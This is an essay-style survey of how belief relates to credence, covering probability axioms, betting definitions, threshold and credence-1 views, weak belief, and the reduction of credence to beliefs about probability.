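# How belief relates to credence, and what this means for machine belief

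## Belief, credence and the questions about how they relate

Belief and credence are two attitudes a person can take towards a claim. To believe a claim is to take it to be true. To have a credence in it is to be confident of it to some degree, usually written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Traditional epistemology, the part of philosophy that asks what knowledge is and when people have good reason for their opinions, works mostly with belief. Formal epistemology, which models opinion with probability, works mostly with credence. People seem to have both attitudes, often towards the same claim, and philosophers disagree about how the two are related. On the credence-first view, belief reduces to credence; on the belief-first view, credence reduces to belief; and dualists hold that neither reduces to the other.

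A woman believes that the sun will rise tomorrow and that she will go to the gym later today. She is much surer of the sunrise, because her motivation to exercise tends to fade as the day goes on. Jackson uses these examples in *The Cognitive Science of Credence* and puts her own credence at around 0.8 for the gym visit and 0.9999 or higher for the sunrise. The main reason for having the notion of credence is to capture this difference in confidence, which a list of the woman's beliefs would leave out.

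### Belief

On the traditional picture, someone who considers a claim can believe it, disbelieve it (believe that it is false), or withhold judgment. Most people withhold judgment about whether a fair coin will land heads. Someone who has never considered the question is not withholding judgment, and in *Belief*, a survey article for cognitive scientists, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) count having no attitude as a separate case.

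Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. "I believe that" often signals faith-like conviction or even doubt, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out, but the philosophical term implies neither. A person can also believe something without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of believing that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, and only a few such beliefs can be at the front of anyone's mind at once. The object of a belief is a proposition, the thing a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief.

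Philosophers of mind disagree about what it takes to believe something. Representationalists hold that believing a proposition means having a mental representation with that content, ready for use in reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists hold that it means being disposed to act (and, on more liberal versions, to feel and reason) as though the proposition were true, whatever the internal mechanism. Interpretationists hold that it means behaving in a pattern that an outside observer can predict or make sense of by attributing that belief. Functionalism is compatible with more than one of these views. Functionalists identify a belief by its typical causes, including evidence, and its typical effects, including action, and can accept stored representations or do without them.

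### The probability axioms

Credences come with a set of rules, and the rules come from probability theory. Andrey Kolmogorov gave the theory its standard axioms in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out a version for sentences, which amounts to this:

1. No claim has a probability below 0.
2. A logical truth has a probability of 1.
3. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

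Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die and gives each face a credence of 1/6. By the third axiom, her credence in an even number must be 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 3/6. To find her credence that the number will be odd or less than 4, she adds 3/6 for the odd numbers to 3/6 for the numbers below 4, then subtracts 2/6 because she has counted 1 and 3 twice. This gives her 4/6.

Credences that obey the axioms are probabilistically coherent. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not is incoherent, since exactly one of the two must be true and the credences should add up to 1. Coherence is roughly to credences what logical consistency is to beliefs, and both are weak requirements. The axioms constrain how credences relate to one another but not where they start, so a person can be coherent and still be nearly certain of something absurd. Many philosophers add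 a rule for learning, called conditioning. Under this rule, when a person becomes certain of some evidence, her new credence in each claim should equal her earlier credence in that claim given the evidence. If the die-roller learns only that the number is odd, her credence that it is a 1 should go from 1/6 to 1/3.

### What a credence is

None of this tells us what the numbers measure. An early answer was readiness to bet. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher writing in 1926, described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and made betting prices the definition. In outline:

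> A person's credence in E is p if and only if p is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket worth 1 if E is true and nothing if E is false.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. In Jackson's example, someone willing to pay 80 cents for it has a credence of 0.8 in rain, and someone who will pay only 10 cents has a credence of 0.1. The price matches the credence because a person who is 0.8 confident of rain should value the ticket at 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0, or 80 cents. But a dollar means more to a poor person than to a billionaire, so their prices could differ even if they are equally confident of rain. The stricter definition therefore puts the prize in units of utility, a measure of how much the person values an outcome.

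The definition leads to the Dutch book argument for coherence. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and a man has a credence of 0.3 in each but only 0.5 in "A or B", although the third axiom requires 0.6. By the definition, he will buy a ticket on A for 0.3 and a ticket on B for 0.3, and will sell a ticket on "A or B" for 0.5. He has paid 0.6 and received 0.5. If A or B happens, he collects 1 on one ticket and owes 1 on another; if neither happens, no ticket pays. He loses 0.1 in both cases. Anyone whose prices break the axioms can be offered a set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way, and a converse theorem shows that no such set exists for a person whose prices obey them.

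But the betting account has several problems as a definition. People sometimes bet so as to hide what they think. A bet can also change the facts, as when someone bets a large sum that she will sleep well and then lies awake worrying about it. It might be enough to define credence by the prices a person regards as fair, rather than by the bets she would make. The best-known counterexample also applies to this revised definition. In *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen Buddhist monk looking out over a valley, sure that the mountain on the far side is Everest and not K2. He has no preferences, so no price for a bet seems better or worse to him than any other. If such a monk is possible, he has credences but no betting prices, so the two cannot be the same thing.

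A Zen monk with no preferences may not be possible. One reply recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that even a monk with no interest in worldly goods would prefer some things to others, such as truth to falsehood. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) reports that philosophers now often dismiss the betting approach to credence out of hand because of cases like this one. That seems a bit quick. The case is a problem for the view that credences just are betting dispositions, but not for the weaker view that bets are decent evidence of confidence in people who do want things. Jackson takes a similar position, treating betting behaviour as a useful but imperfect guide.

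A more general proposal replaces bets with preferences of every kind. It rests on representation theorems, mathematical results that derive credences and utilities together from a person's preferences. As Meacham and Weisberg explain in *Rejecting Representationalism* (2011), these theorems typically show that if someone's preferences satisfy certain constraints, then there is exactly one probability function and one utility function on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. In some versions, the uniqueness is only approximate. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. One of the constraints is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

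Ramsey's own construction shows how credences can come out of preferences alone. He begins with a proposition N whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose she prefers A to B, and is indifferent between getting A if N is true and B otherwise, and getting B if N is true and A otherwise. Then her credence in N must be 1/2, because any other credence would tip her towards one of the gambles. With such a proposition in hand, and some further assumptions about her preferences, Ramsey can build a scale of utilities. Credences in everything else follow. If she is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is false, then

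> P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

where u is utility. Say that a picnic in dry weather is worth 10 to her, a picnic in the rain 0, and an afternoon at the cinema 7. If she cannot choose between the cinema and the picnic, her credence that it will stay dry is (7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7.

Preferences depend on more than credences and desires. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Someone inferring their credences from that preference might wrongly conclude that they think the insect is dangerous. A defender can answer that these people have the right credences but put a very low value on touching cockroaches. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility has to include every passing fear and impulse, it becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximise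 it is no longer interesting. This objection weakens the claim that the theorem describes desire and confidence as we ordinarily understand them, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself.

Real people also break the constraints. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, and psychologists have documented many other, less familiar violations. Even for someone whose preferences meet every constraint, the theorem proves only that we can represent her as having certain credences. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one. They also imagine giving Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's credences and utilities while leaving his preferences unchanged. The theorem would assign him exactly the same numbers as before.

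Partly because of these objections, many epistemologists now think of credence as something close to everyday confidence, a state that people can notice in themselves and report. On this understanding, credences need not be precise numbers or satisfy the probability axioms, which describe how confidence ought to behave. It is less clear what confidence is. Eriksson and Hájek sketched a primitivist answer, on which credence cannot be defined in other terms, though Hájek has since given it up. A functionalist would identify credence by its causes and effects, as functionalists do with belief, and would treat action as one effect among others. Jackson notes that philosophers have hardly tried to extend the standard theories of belief to credence, apart from dispositionalism and perhaps interpretationism.

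### Four questions

The question of how belief relates to credence combines several questions. In *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), Jackson separates three questions about what people's minds are like from a fourth about what rationality requires.

**Do both attitudes exist?** Some philosophers doubt that people have beliefs. Jackson counts Richard Jeffrey and Richard Pettigrew among those sympathetic to the idea that belief is a leftover from folk psychology, the everyday theory with which people explain one another's behaviour. If that idea is right, anyone who says that a friend believes something is mistaken. Richard Holton argues instead that humans cannot form credences, though he allows that they have "partial beliefs", which come in degrees. If "credence" means little more than a level of confidence, almost nobody denies that it exists. An eliminativist about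 belief denies that anyone believes the sun will rise, whereas a credence-first philosopher accepts that people believe it and holds that their believing it consists in being confident enough of it.

**Does either reduce to the other?** The credence-first view, the belief-first view and dualism answer this question differently. Jackson finds at least three things "reduce" might mean. The simplest is identity, on which beliefs just are credences of some sort. But if belief is identical to high credence, then high credence is also identical to belief, so identity alone doesn't support the credence-first claim that credence is more basic. The second is supervenience, on which there can be no difference in belief without a difference in credence, so two people with all the same credences would have to have all the same beliefs. The most demanding is grounding, on which a person has her beliefs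 in virtue of having her credences, and the credences explain the beliefs. Grounding generally implies supervenience, but the reverse doesn't hold, since two things can vary together without either explaining the other.

**How independent are belief and credence?** Jackson calls this the independence question, and answering the reduction question does not settle it. A weak dualist holds that belief and high credence are separate states that always occur together. Whether this view counts as dualism depends on what "reduce" means. If reduction is only supervenience, a perfect correlation may be enough for belief to reduce to credence. A strong dualist thinks the two can occur separately, so someone might believe a claim while having a low credence in it. Two philosophers who disagree about whether belief "reduces" to credence may both accept the correlation and differ only over what explains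 it.

**How does rational belief relate to rational credence?** People can be overconfident and can hold contradictory beliefs, so the way their beliefs and credences actually relate doesn't settle how they should. Some philosophers take the rules for credence as basic. On their view, a person should keep her credences coherent, update them by conditioning, and then believe whatever has a high enough credence. Others start from belief, arguing that what a person believes determines which possibilities she takes seriously when she makes a decision. Each attitude may instead have its own rules, with coherence governing credence and consistency governing belief.

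### The threshold view and the Lockean thesis

Some answers to the reduction question link belief to high credence, as do some answers to the question about rationality, and the two claims are easy to confuse. The threshold view is the descriptive claim that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some level. The Lockean thesis is the norm that a person ought to believe something exactly when her rational credence in it is high. Some authors use the name "Lockean thesis" for both. Jackson doesn't object to the shared name but insists on distinguishing the two claims.

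Suppose the level is 0.9, and a man sincerely says he believes his team will win, though his credence is only 0.6. A defender of the threshold view has to say that he is wrong about himself, because a credence of 0.6 is too low to be a belief. A defender of the Lockean thesis can accept that he believes it and say that he ought not to. The thesis is therefore compatible with dualism, while the threshold view is not. The lottery paradox, which relies on the near-certainty that any given ticket will lose, is primarily a problem for the Lockean thesis. It is a problem for the threshold view only if someone can be that sure a ticket will lose without believing it.

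The two claims do not combine well if they share a single threshold. If believing something simply is having a credence of at least 0.9 in it, then people believe it exactly when their credence reaches 0.9. Nobody could then disobey the instruction to believe when and only when one's credence reaches 0.9, and Jackson concludes that we learn nothing interesting about rational belief from it. If the thesis is read as being about *rational* credence, a person can still go wrong by being 0.95 confident on evidence that supports only 0.5. But her mistake is overconfidence, which the rules for credence already prohibit, so the thesis adds no further demand on her beliefs.

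A credence-first philosopher could avoid this problem by setting two thresholds, say 0.7 for a credence to count as a belief and 0.9 for the belief to be rational. Someone with a credence of 0.8 would then believe the claim irrationally. Jackson knows of nobody who defends this view. She concludes that anyone who wants an informative rule connecting belief with credence will most naturally be a dualist, and she doubts that writers who propose such rules can be entirely neutral about the nature of the attitudes, even if they claim to be. Her warning is fair, but at least one belief-first view also allows an informative rule. On that view, a credence of 0.9 in rain is a belief that the probability of rain is 0.9. A person could hold that belief without believing that it will rain, so she could break a rule telling her to move from one to the other.

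## The view that belief is high credence

On the credence-first view, people have one basic attitude, confidence, and believe whatever they are confident enough of. If a credence of 0.8 is high enough, the woman in the earlier example believes both that the sun will rise and that she will go to the gym. She is surer of the sunrise because her credence in it is higher.

The view also fits easily with decision theory, in which what a person should choose depends on their credences and the values they place on outcomes. Suppose a man is booking a train for a trip that might fall through. An ordinary ticket costs $40, and a refundable one costs $50. The refundable ticket has an expected cost of $50 × c, where c is his credence that the trip will go ahead, so he should buy it only if c is below 0.8. At a credence of 0.9 its expected cost is $45, and at 0.7 it is $35. Knowing only that he believes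 the trip will go ahead isn't enough to work out which ticket he should buy.

Philosophers who accept both belief and credence therefore have to explain what belief adds. Jackson calls this the Bayesian challenge and traces it to Mark Kaplan. The man's beliefs make no difference to his choice if they lead him to the same ticket as his credences. If they lead him to the other ticket, he does better to follow his credences, which take account of the chance that the trip falls through.

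Dorst makes a similar point with a parable in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*. A philosopher called Billy announces that he has discovered a new attitude, "thredence", which makes it reasonable to accept bets at roughly 2 to 1. People have thredence exactly when their credence is at least 0.3 and below 0.4, so Billy has only named a range of credences. Dorst thinks philosophers should posit a mental state only if it helps explain what agents do, and a belief that people have exactly when their credence is high seems no more useful than thredence.

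### Where the threshold might lie

The simplest version sets a single threshold for every claim and occasion, usually between 0.5 and 1. The standard objection is that any particular number is arbitrary. If people believe things at 0.9, it is hard to see why they shouldn't believe them at 0.89. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson have suggested about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, as the threshold for rational belief, and Jackson notes that a credence-first philosopher could adopt it as the threshold for belief itself. That would at least give a reason for the number, though few people would notice any change in their minds as their confidence passed it.

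A better reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, yet some people are clearly tall, and being tall is just a matter of height. Richard Foley, one of the view's best-known defenders, describes believing a claim as being "sufficiently confident" of it, which doesn't specify a number. Dorst compares believing with being flat, busy or heavy. A road is flat if it is flat enough for the purpose at hand, and that doesn't make flatness mysterious. Vagueness removes the need for a sharp line, but it doesn't explain why belief begins at a credence of around 0.9, if it does, rather than around 0.6.

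If belief requires only a credence above some threshold, the same evidence may also permit either believing a claim or withholding judgment. Suppose that the threshold is 0.8 and that a body of evidence allows a reasonable person any credence from 0.75 to 0.85. Of two people with that evidence, one could believe the claim and the other withhold judgment without either making a mistake. Jackson, in *Belief and Credence*, sees no principled reason to rule out a permitted range that straddles the threshold. Philosophers who think that evidence always settles whether to believe therefore have some reason to look for another view.

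Others hold that the threshold varies with the context or with the stakes, meaning how much a person loses if she acts on a false claim. Jackson lists Kent Bach, Dorit Ganson, Michael Pace and Brian Weatherson among them. Weatherson proposed in 2005 that, roughly, a person believes a claim if taking it for granted would make no difference to what she does. Ganson similarly ties belief to a willingness to act as if the claim were true.

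Suppose a cook with no allergies is 0.95 confident that a stew contains no nuts. She would eat it whether or not she took this for granted, so on Weatherson's account she believes that it contains no nuts. Then a guest with a severe nut allergy asks for a bowl. Suppose serving the stew is worth 1 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and serving something else is worth 0. The expected value of serving the stew is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05, so she should serve something else. But she would serve the stew if she took it for granted that it contained no nuts, so she no longer believes this, although her credence is still 0.95. For this choice, belief would require a credence above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

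This account gives a reason for the threshold's position, but it allows the cook to stop believing that the stew has no nuts without learning anything about the stew. Some people will find that natural, since she may well stop saying so flatly. A critic can answer that she believes it as much as before and is just no longer willing to rely on it. According to Jackson, Weatherson later moved to a less reductive view. Belief might also depend on more than the credence in the claim itself. Jackson mentions the possibility that it depends on a person's credences as a whole, and Hannes Leitgeb holds that a rational belief requires the high credence to be stable.

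### Belief as credence 1

Setting the threshold at 1 avoids having to choose a lower number. Isaac Levi, Ralph Wedgwood, Roger Clarke, Daniel Greco and Dylan Dodd have all defended versions of this view, and Greco emphasises its simplicity. Jackson observes that a credence of 0.99 in rain leaves open the possibility that it isn't raining in a way that a belief in rain does not, and a threshold of 1 captures this difference. People tend to treat what they believe as true when they reason, and they treat claims with credence 1 in the same way. If two claims each have a probability of 1, so does their conjunction, whereas the conjunction of two claims at 0.99 can have a probability as low as 0.98.

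Betting poses a problem for the view that belief is a credence of 1. Suppose a woman believes that it will be sunny tomorrow, and someone offers her a bet that pays her a cent if it is but takes her house if it isn't. If her credence in sunshine is 1, the expected value of the bet is 1 × $0.01 minus 0 times the value of the house, or one cent. According to decision theory, she should accept. Yet most people who believe it will be sunny would rightly refuse.

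Some defenders reply that credence and betting are less closely linked than this calculation assumes. They can say this because betting behaviour is a poor definition of credence anyway. But the reply weakens their case, because the direct connection with decision theory was one of the main reasons for reducing belief to credence.

Clarke keeps the connection by making what a person gives credence 1 depend on the alternatives she is taking seriously at the time. While the woman plans a picnic, she may not be considering rain, so her credence in sunshine is 1 and she believes that it will be sunny. The offer of the bet makes her consider rain, and her credence drops to, say, 0.9. She should then refuse the bet, as decision theory recommends. But as long as she takes rain seriously, she doesn't believe that it will be sunny.

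The view that belief is credence 1 also has difficulty explaining why people are surer of some of their beliefs than of others. Jackson believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will be sunny tomorrow, and is surer of the arithmetic. We would expect this if the threshold for belief were below 1, but if both beliefs are credences of 1, the arithmetic cannot have a higher credence. Defenders can reply that credence 1 is not the same as certainty, so a person could be more certain of one claim than another while giving both a credence of 1. But then something other than credence explains the difference in confidence, which credence was supposed to explain.

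Clarke's version handles this case somewhat better. Once the woman takes more alternatives seriously, she gives some credence to rain and still almost none to an error in the sum, so she is surer of the sum. But she then no longer believes that it will be sunny. Most people would say that they can compare two of their beliefs, notice that one is firmer, and keep both.

### Deriving a threshold from the value of being right

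A different answer to the charge of arbitrariness is to calculate the threshold from what a person stands to gain and lose by believing. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, proved the main result, and Dorst later used it to defend a very different view of belief. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false belief costs W, and withholding is worth 0. For someone whose credence in a claim is c, the expected value of believing it is

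> c × R − (1 − c) × W

This is greater than 0 exactly when

> c > W / (R + W)

If R is 1 and W is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At a credence of 0.9, the expected value of believing is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. At 0.7 it is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so withholding is better. At exactly 0.8 the two options tie, so either is acceptable.

If the value of a true belief (R) were greater than the disvalue of a false one (W), someone about to toss a fair coin could gain by believing both that it will land heads and that it will land tails. One belief would be true and the other false, so her net gain would be R − W however the coin landed. Easwaran therefore assumes that W is at least as large as R, and Dorst that it is larger, so the threshold cannot fall below 0.5. Both connect the two values with an 1896 lecture by William James. A person could secure every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error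 by believing nothing, so she has to decide how much each aim matters. James thought that this decision depended partly on her "passional nature".

To extend the result to everything a person believes, Easwaran and Dorst add up the scores of her individual beliefs. She then does best by applying the threshold to each claim separately. Some philosophers doubt that the value of a set of beliefs is just the sum of the values of its members, so Dorst gives a second proof that doesn't rely on this assumption. In outline, he imagines someone forming her beliefs one at a time and shows that the last claim she considers must have a threshold. Since any claim could have come last, and the order shouldn't affect what it is rational for her to believe, every claim has a threshold.

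Neither proof requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, or requires her to believe the conjunction of any two things she believes. Levi and Patrick Maher also asked what to believe given the value of truth, but they assumed closure, and Dorst thinks this is the only reason they didn't arrive at a threshold. Anyone convinced by lottery cases that rational beliefs must be closed under conjunction will want to reject one of Dorst's assumptions.

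If truth and falsity are all that matter in a belief, a rational person will believe whatever passes her threshold. The derivation doesn't tell her which threshold to have, because that depends on how much she values being right (R) and minds being wrong (W). With R fixed at 1, the threshold is 0.75 if W is 3 and 0.9 if W is 9. A critic can therefore still object that the values are arbitrary. But this is some progress, because it is easier to accept that people differ in how much they mind being wrong than that belief begins at 0.8 for no reason.

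The derivation also leaves open what belief is. A dualist can treat the formula as a rule connecting two separate states. Easwaran takes beliefs to be real and treats the probabilities as a numerical summary of them. Dorst uses the thredence argument to draw the opposite conclusion. He reasons that if we can work out a rational person's beliefs from her credences and her context, we need not suppose that she has beliefs as a separate kind of state.

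This last step is weaker than the proof, partly because the proof is about rational people, and real people seem able to believe things that their credences don't support. Dorst replies that philosophers already explain irrationality without appealing to beliefs. Someone who is indifferent to a bet often stays indifferent when the prize goes up by a dollar. Imprecise credences can explain this, but precise credences can't, even with beliefs added. If a man seems to think on some occasions that Main Street runs north–south and on others east–west, we can model him as having two separate sets of opinions, each internally coherent. These examples show that beliefs don't explain every irregularity in human thought, but beliefs may still explain some. Some dualists think that beliefs make reasoning manageable for people who can't keep track of every small chance, and Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder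 add that beliefs are more stable than high credences.

The reduction also has the same problem as combining the threshold view with the Lockean thesis. The formula compares believing with withholding at a given credence, but on the threshold view only one of them is possible at that credence. A credence-first philosopher can still use R and W to explain why the threshold for belief lies where it does, but not to give anyone a rule about what to believe.

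Dorst has a more convincing answer to an objection from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. They point out that a true belief is completely right, whereas a credence of 0.98 in a truth still falls short of the ideal, which suggests that belief and credence are different states. Dorst compares this to an exam on which a student scores 98 and gets an A. Her grade is the best possible even though her score isn't, and the grade depends only on the score. We could likewise judge one state by two standards. The objection therefore doesn't show that belief is more than credence, although the comparison doesn't rule this out.

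### How weak ordinary belief might be

Most of the thresholds so far have been fairly high. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that everyday belief only requires thinking something likely. They hold that a speaker needs something close to complete confidence to assert outright that it is raining, but can believe that it is raining while being much less sure.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from how people talk. "Tim thinks the dog is outside, but he doesn't believe she is" sounds odd, which suggests that thinking and believing are the same state. "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is" also sounds odd, which suggests that finding something probable is enough for thinking it. By contrast, "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. This work persuaded Dorst, who prefers to test claims about belief with the word "think" because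 philosophers often use "believe" in a technical sense. In the conversations he recorded, speakers said "think" 95 times and "believe" 3 times.

The required credence may even be below one half. Suppose three horses have chances of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 of winning a race. If you ask people which horse they think will win, they will naturally name the first, although it will probably lose. But people can also decline to believe much more likely things. In Dorst's example, a study finds a 0.9 chance that a new fundamental particle exists, and he doesn't yet think that it does. If these reports are literally true, no fixed threshold fits both.

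Dorst explains the variation by letting R and W depend on the claim and on the question under discussion. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people have one each. When asked who he thinks will win, Dorst answers that Steve will. Before he is asked, he might set R at 1 and W at 2 for all claims about winning and losing. This puts the threshold at 2/3, so he believes neither that Steve will win (0.48) nor that Steve will lose (0.52). Once asked, he can name a winner without worrying too much about being wrong, which lowers W for "Steve will win." If W falls below about 0.923 while R stays at 1, the threshold for that claim drops below 0.48, and he believes it.

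When asked instead whether Steve will win or lose, Dorst says that Steve will lose, because this question gives both answers the same values and losing is more likely. If Steve had only 5 tickets and 995 people had one each, Dorst would say that he had no idea who would win, although Steve would still have the best chance. For Steve's 0.005 chance to meet the threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be no more than 1/199 of the value of a right one. Someone who made clear that she wanted only a best guess might still get the answer "Steve, I guess". Dorst adds a condition that raises the threshold for a claim's negation whenever the threshold for the claim falls below one half, so that nobody can rationally believe both.

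People who answer "I think Steve will win" may, though, just be cooperating with a question that presupposes an answer. Dorst points out that when people are asked who they are *sure* will win, they don't cooperate in this way, but say they aren't sure of anyone. This shows that thinking something requires less than being sure of it, but not that the answer reports a belief, because by Dorst's own account people are just as ready to say who they *guess* or *suspect* will win.

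Clarke, who defends the view that belief is credence 1, has challenged the linguistic evidence that belief is weak. One test for a weak verb concerns negation. "I don't think it will rain" usually means that the speaker thinks it won't, while "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean that she is certain it won't. "Think" and "believe" both pass this test. In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke finds several other everyday English expressions for attributing belief that fail both this test and a second one that Hawthorne and his colleagues use. He concludes that even if "believe" and "think" refer to something weak, this need not be the only ordinary notion of belief. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a separate problem about beliefs in conditionals, such as the belief that the match will be off if it rains.

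If belief is as weak as Dorst says, it can't play many of the roles philosophers have wanted it to play. Someone who thinks Steve will win hasn't ruled out his losing, and wouldn't use his victory as a premise when making plans. Dorst accepts this and assigns those roles to being sure, which he identifies with having a credence of 1 in the context. He follows Clarke and Greco here, except that they call this state belief. Their disagreement may be more about the word "belief" than about people's minds. Evidence about English can help settle what "believe" means, but not which state people rely on when they reason.

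### Doing without belief

If credences can do most of what beliefs are supposed to do, and philosophers can't agree on which credences to call beliefs, it may be better to give up the notion of belief altogether, as Richard Jeffrey was inclined to do in a 1970 essay. A weather forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain isn't mistaken if the day turns out dry. On the Bayesian position that Easwaran describes, she only has to follow the rules for credence, and she has no further attitude that could be true or false. Bayesians who hold this position can also explain why people think they have beliefs. We can't observe our own credences perfectly, so we are likely to mistake a very high one, say above 0.99, for a different kind of state.

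The proposal is simple, and it removes the need to find a threshold. But as Jackson notes, it requires an extensive account of how everyday talk about the mind has gone wrong. If people say that a man ran to the station because he believed his train left at noon, Jeffrey's sympathisers have to explain his running by his high credence instead. A credence-first philosopher can reply that this high credence is the belief.

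Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much belief requires. If believing something means treating the question as settled, and people are rarely certain enough to do that, then many ordinary reports of belief may be false, which strengthens the case for elimination. If Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre are right that belief requires only thinking something likely, then people have beliefs all the time and the case for elimination is weak.

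Credences have problems too. Easwaran points out that Jeffrey himself thought no single pair of probability and utility functions represents a person. Two different sets of credences, each with its own utilities, can fit all of a person's preferences equally well. Anyone who gives up the concept of belief because it has no clear boundary would have to explain why a credence of exactly 0.7 is any more real.

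## The view that credence is a kind of belief

Credence can also be reduced to belief. On the belief-first view, to be confident of something to some degree is to have a belief about how likely it is. The woman who is surer of the sunrise than of her gym visit believes that the sunrise is almost certain and that the gym visit has a probability of about 0.8, so the difference in her confidence is a difference in what she believes rather than in how strongly she believes it.

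Few philosophers have defended this view at length. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, do so, although only Moon accepts it. Jackson is a dualist who thinks that others have dismissed it too quickly. In outline, their version is:

> To have a credence of X in p is to believe that M p, where M is an expression of likelihood or possibility that corresponds to X.

M can be "it is 0.6 likely that", "probably" or "it might be that". Philosophers call these expressions epistemic modals, because they concern what is probable or possible given someone's knowledge or evidence.

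In the simplest case, a coin toss, someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 believes that the probability of heads is 0.5. Most credences are less exact. In an example from Jackson, a high credence that it will snow tomorrow is a belief, without a number, that it will probably snow. A hunch can be vaguer still. A man who half suspects that a colleague is about to resign may believe only that she might, which gives him a credence somewhere above 0. Someone who is nearly sure that she will resign also believes that she might, so if the man's hunch grows stronger, some other belief has to change, such as his belief about whether she is more likely to resign than to stay.

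### Reasons to accept the view

Beliefs about probability can explain much of what philosophers use credences to explain. The man choosing between train tickets needed a probability that his trip would go ahead, and his belief that it is 0.9 likely supplies one. If he also believes that good weather is 0.75 likely, and that the two are independent, he can conclude that both are 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 likely. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) treats this as a minimum requirement for the view, not a reason to accept it. That seems right, because a credence-first philosopher can explain the same decisions with credences.

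Some thoughts about probability are hard to describe as degrees of confidence in a single claim. In Lennertz's example, Amy is wondering whether a package has arrived. She thinks that if her mailman is at least twice as likely to be back from vacation as the post office is to have lost the package, there is an even chance that it has arrived. A belief-first philosopher can treat this as a belief with a complicated content. Someone who thinks the probability is part of the attitude, not its content, seems to need a new kind of attitude that relates three claims, and more kinds for other combinations. A more promising alternative, which Lennertz leaves open, is to treat the thought as a constraint on all of Amy's credences together.

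The belief-first view also gives a short explanation of why credences should be coherent. A person who is 0.75 confident that it will rain and 0.75 confident that it won't has two beliefs about the probability of rain that cannot both be true. This is ordinary inconsistency, and we can show it without a Dutch book argument. But the explanation works only if the everyday notion of probability obeys the probability axioms, and Lennertz concedes that this needs a separate argument.

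Another argument for this view is that it would explain how credences can be knowledge, as Sarah Moss has argued they can. Philosophers usually say that knowledge requires belief. If a credence of 0.5 in heads is a belief that the probability of heads is 0.5, it can be knowledge in the same way as any other belief. But this explanation requires facts about probability to know, and it isn't obvious that there is a fact about how probable our evidence makes it that it rained in Rome on a particular day two thousand years ago.

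Moon and Jackson also cite evidence from everyday speech. "Fred is confident that it will rain, but he doesn't believe it is likely" sounds contradictory, as we would expect if being confident of rain were the same state as believing that rain is likely. They claim only modest support from this, since a sentence can sound odd without being contradictory. A dualist who thinks that confidence and belief about likelihood always occur together would expect the same oddity. The belief-first view is simpler than dualism because it has only one basic attitude, but so does the credence-first view.

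### Holton's denial of credence

Richard Holton goes further, and Jackson quotes his claim that "we cannot form credences at all". Holton accepts that people have beliefs about chances, but thinks they have no second set of states whose strength varies with the probabilities. He points out that English speakers say "I believe there is a one in six chance", not "I have a one in six belief". People also threw dice for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of probability, and it would be strange if they had been calculating with credences all that time without noticing. Holton regards both points as weak evidence, and relies more on a problem that even doctors find difficult.

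Suppose that 1% of women in some group have breast cancer. A mammogram gives a positive result for 90% of the women who have it and for 9% of those who don't. To find the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer, we can use Bayes' rule, which follows from the probability axioms:

> (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reported that fewer than one in ten experienced physicians given a problem of this kind answered correctly. A third of the physicians seemed to ignore how rare the disease is, which here would give an answer of 90%.

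The same information is much easier to use as natural frequencies, or counts of people. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of those 10 will have a positive result. Of the other 990, about 89 will also have a positive result. So 9 of the 98 women with positive results have cancer, a proportion of about 0.09, as before. Given the problem in this form, around half of the physicians got the answer exactly right, and only one in twelve ignored the rarity of the disease. About half of twelve-year-olds can solve such problems as frequencies, and almost none can when the same facts are given as conditional probabilities.

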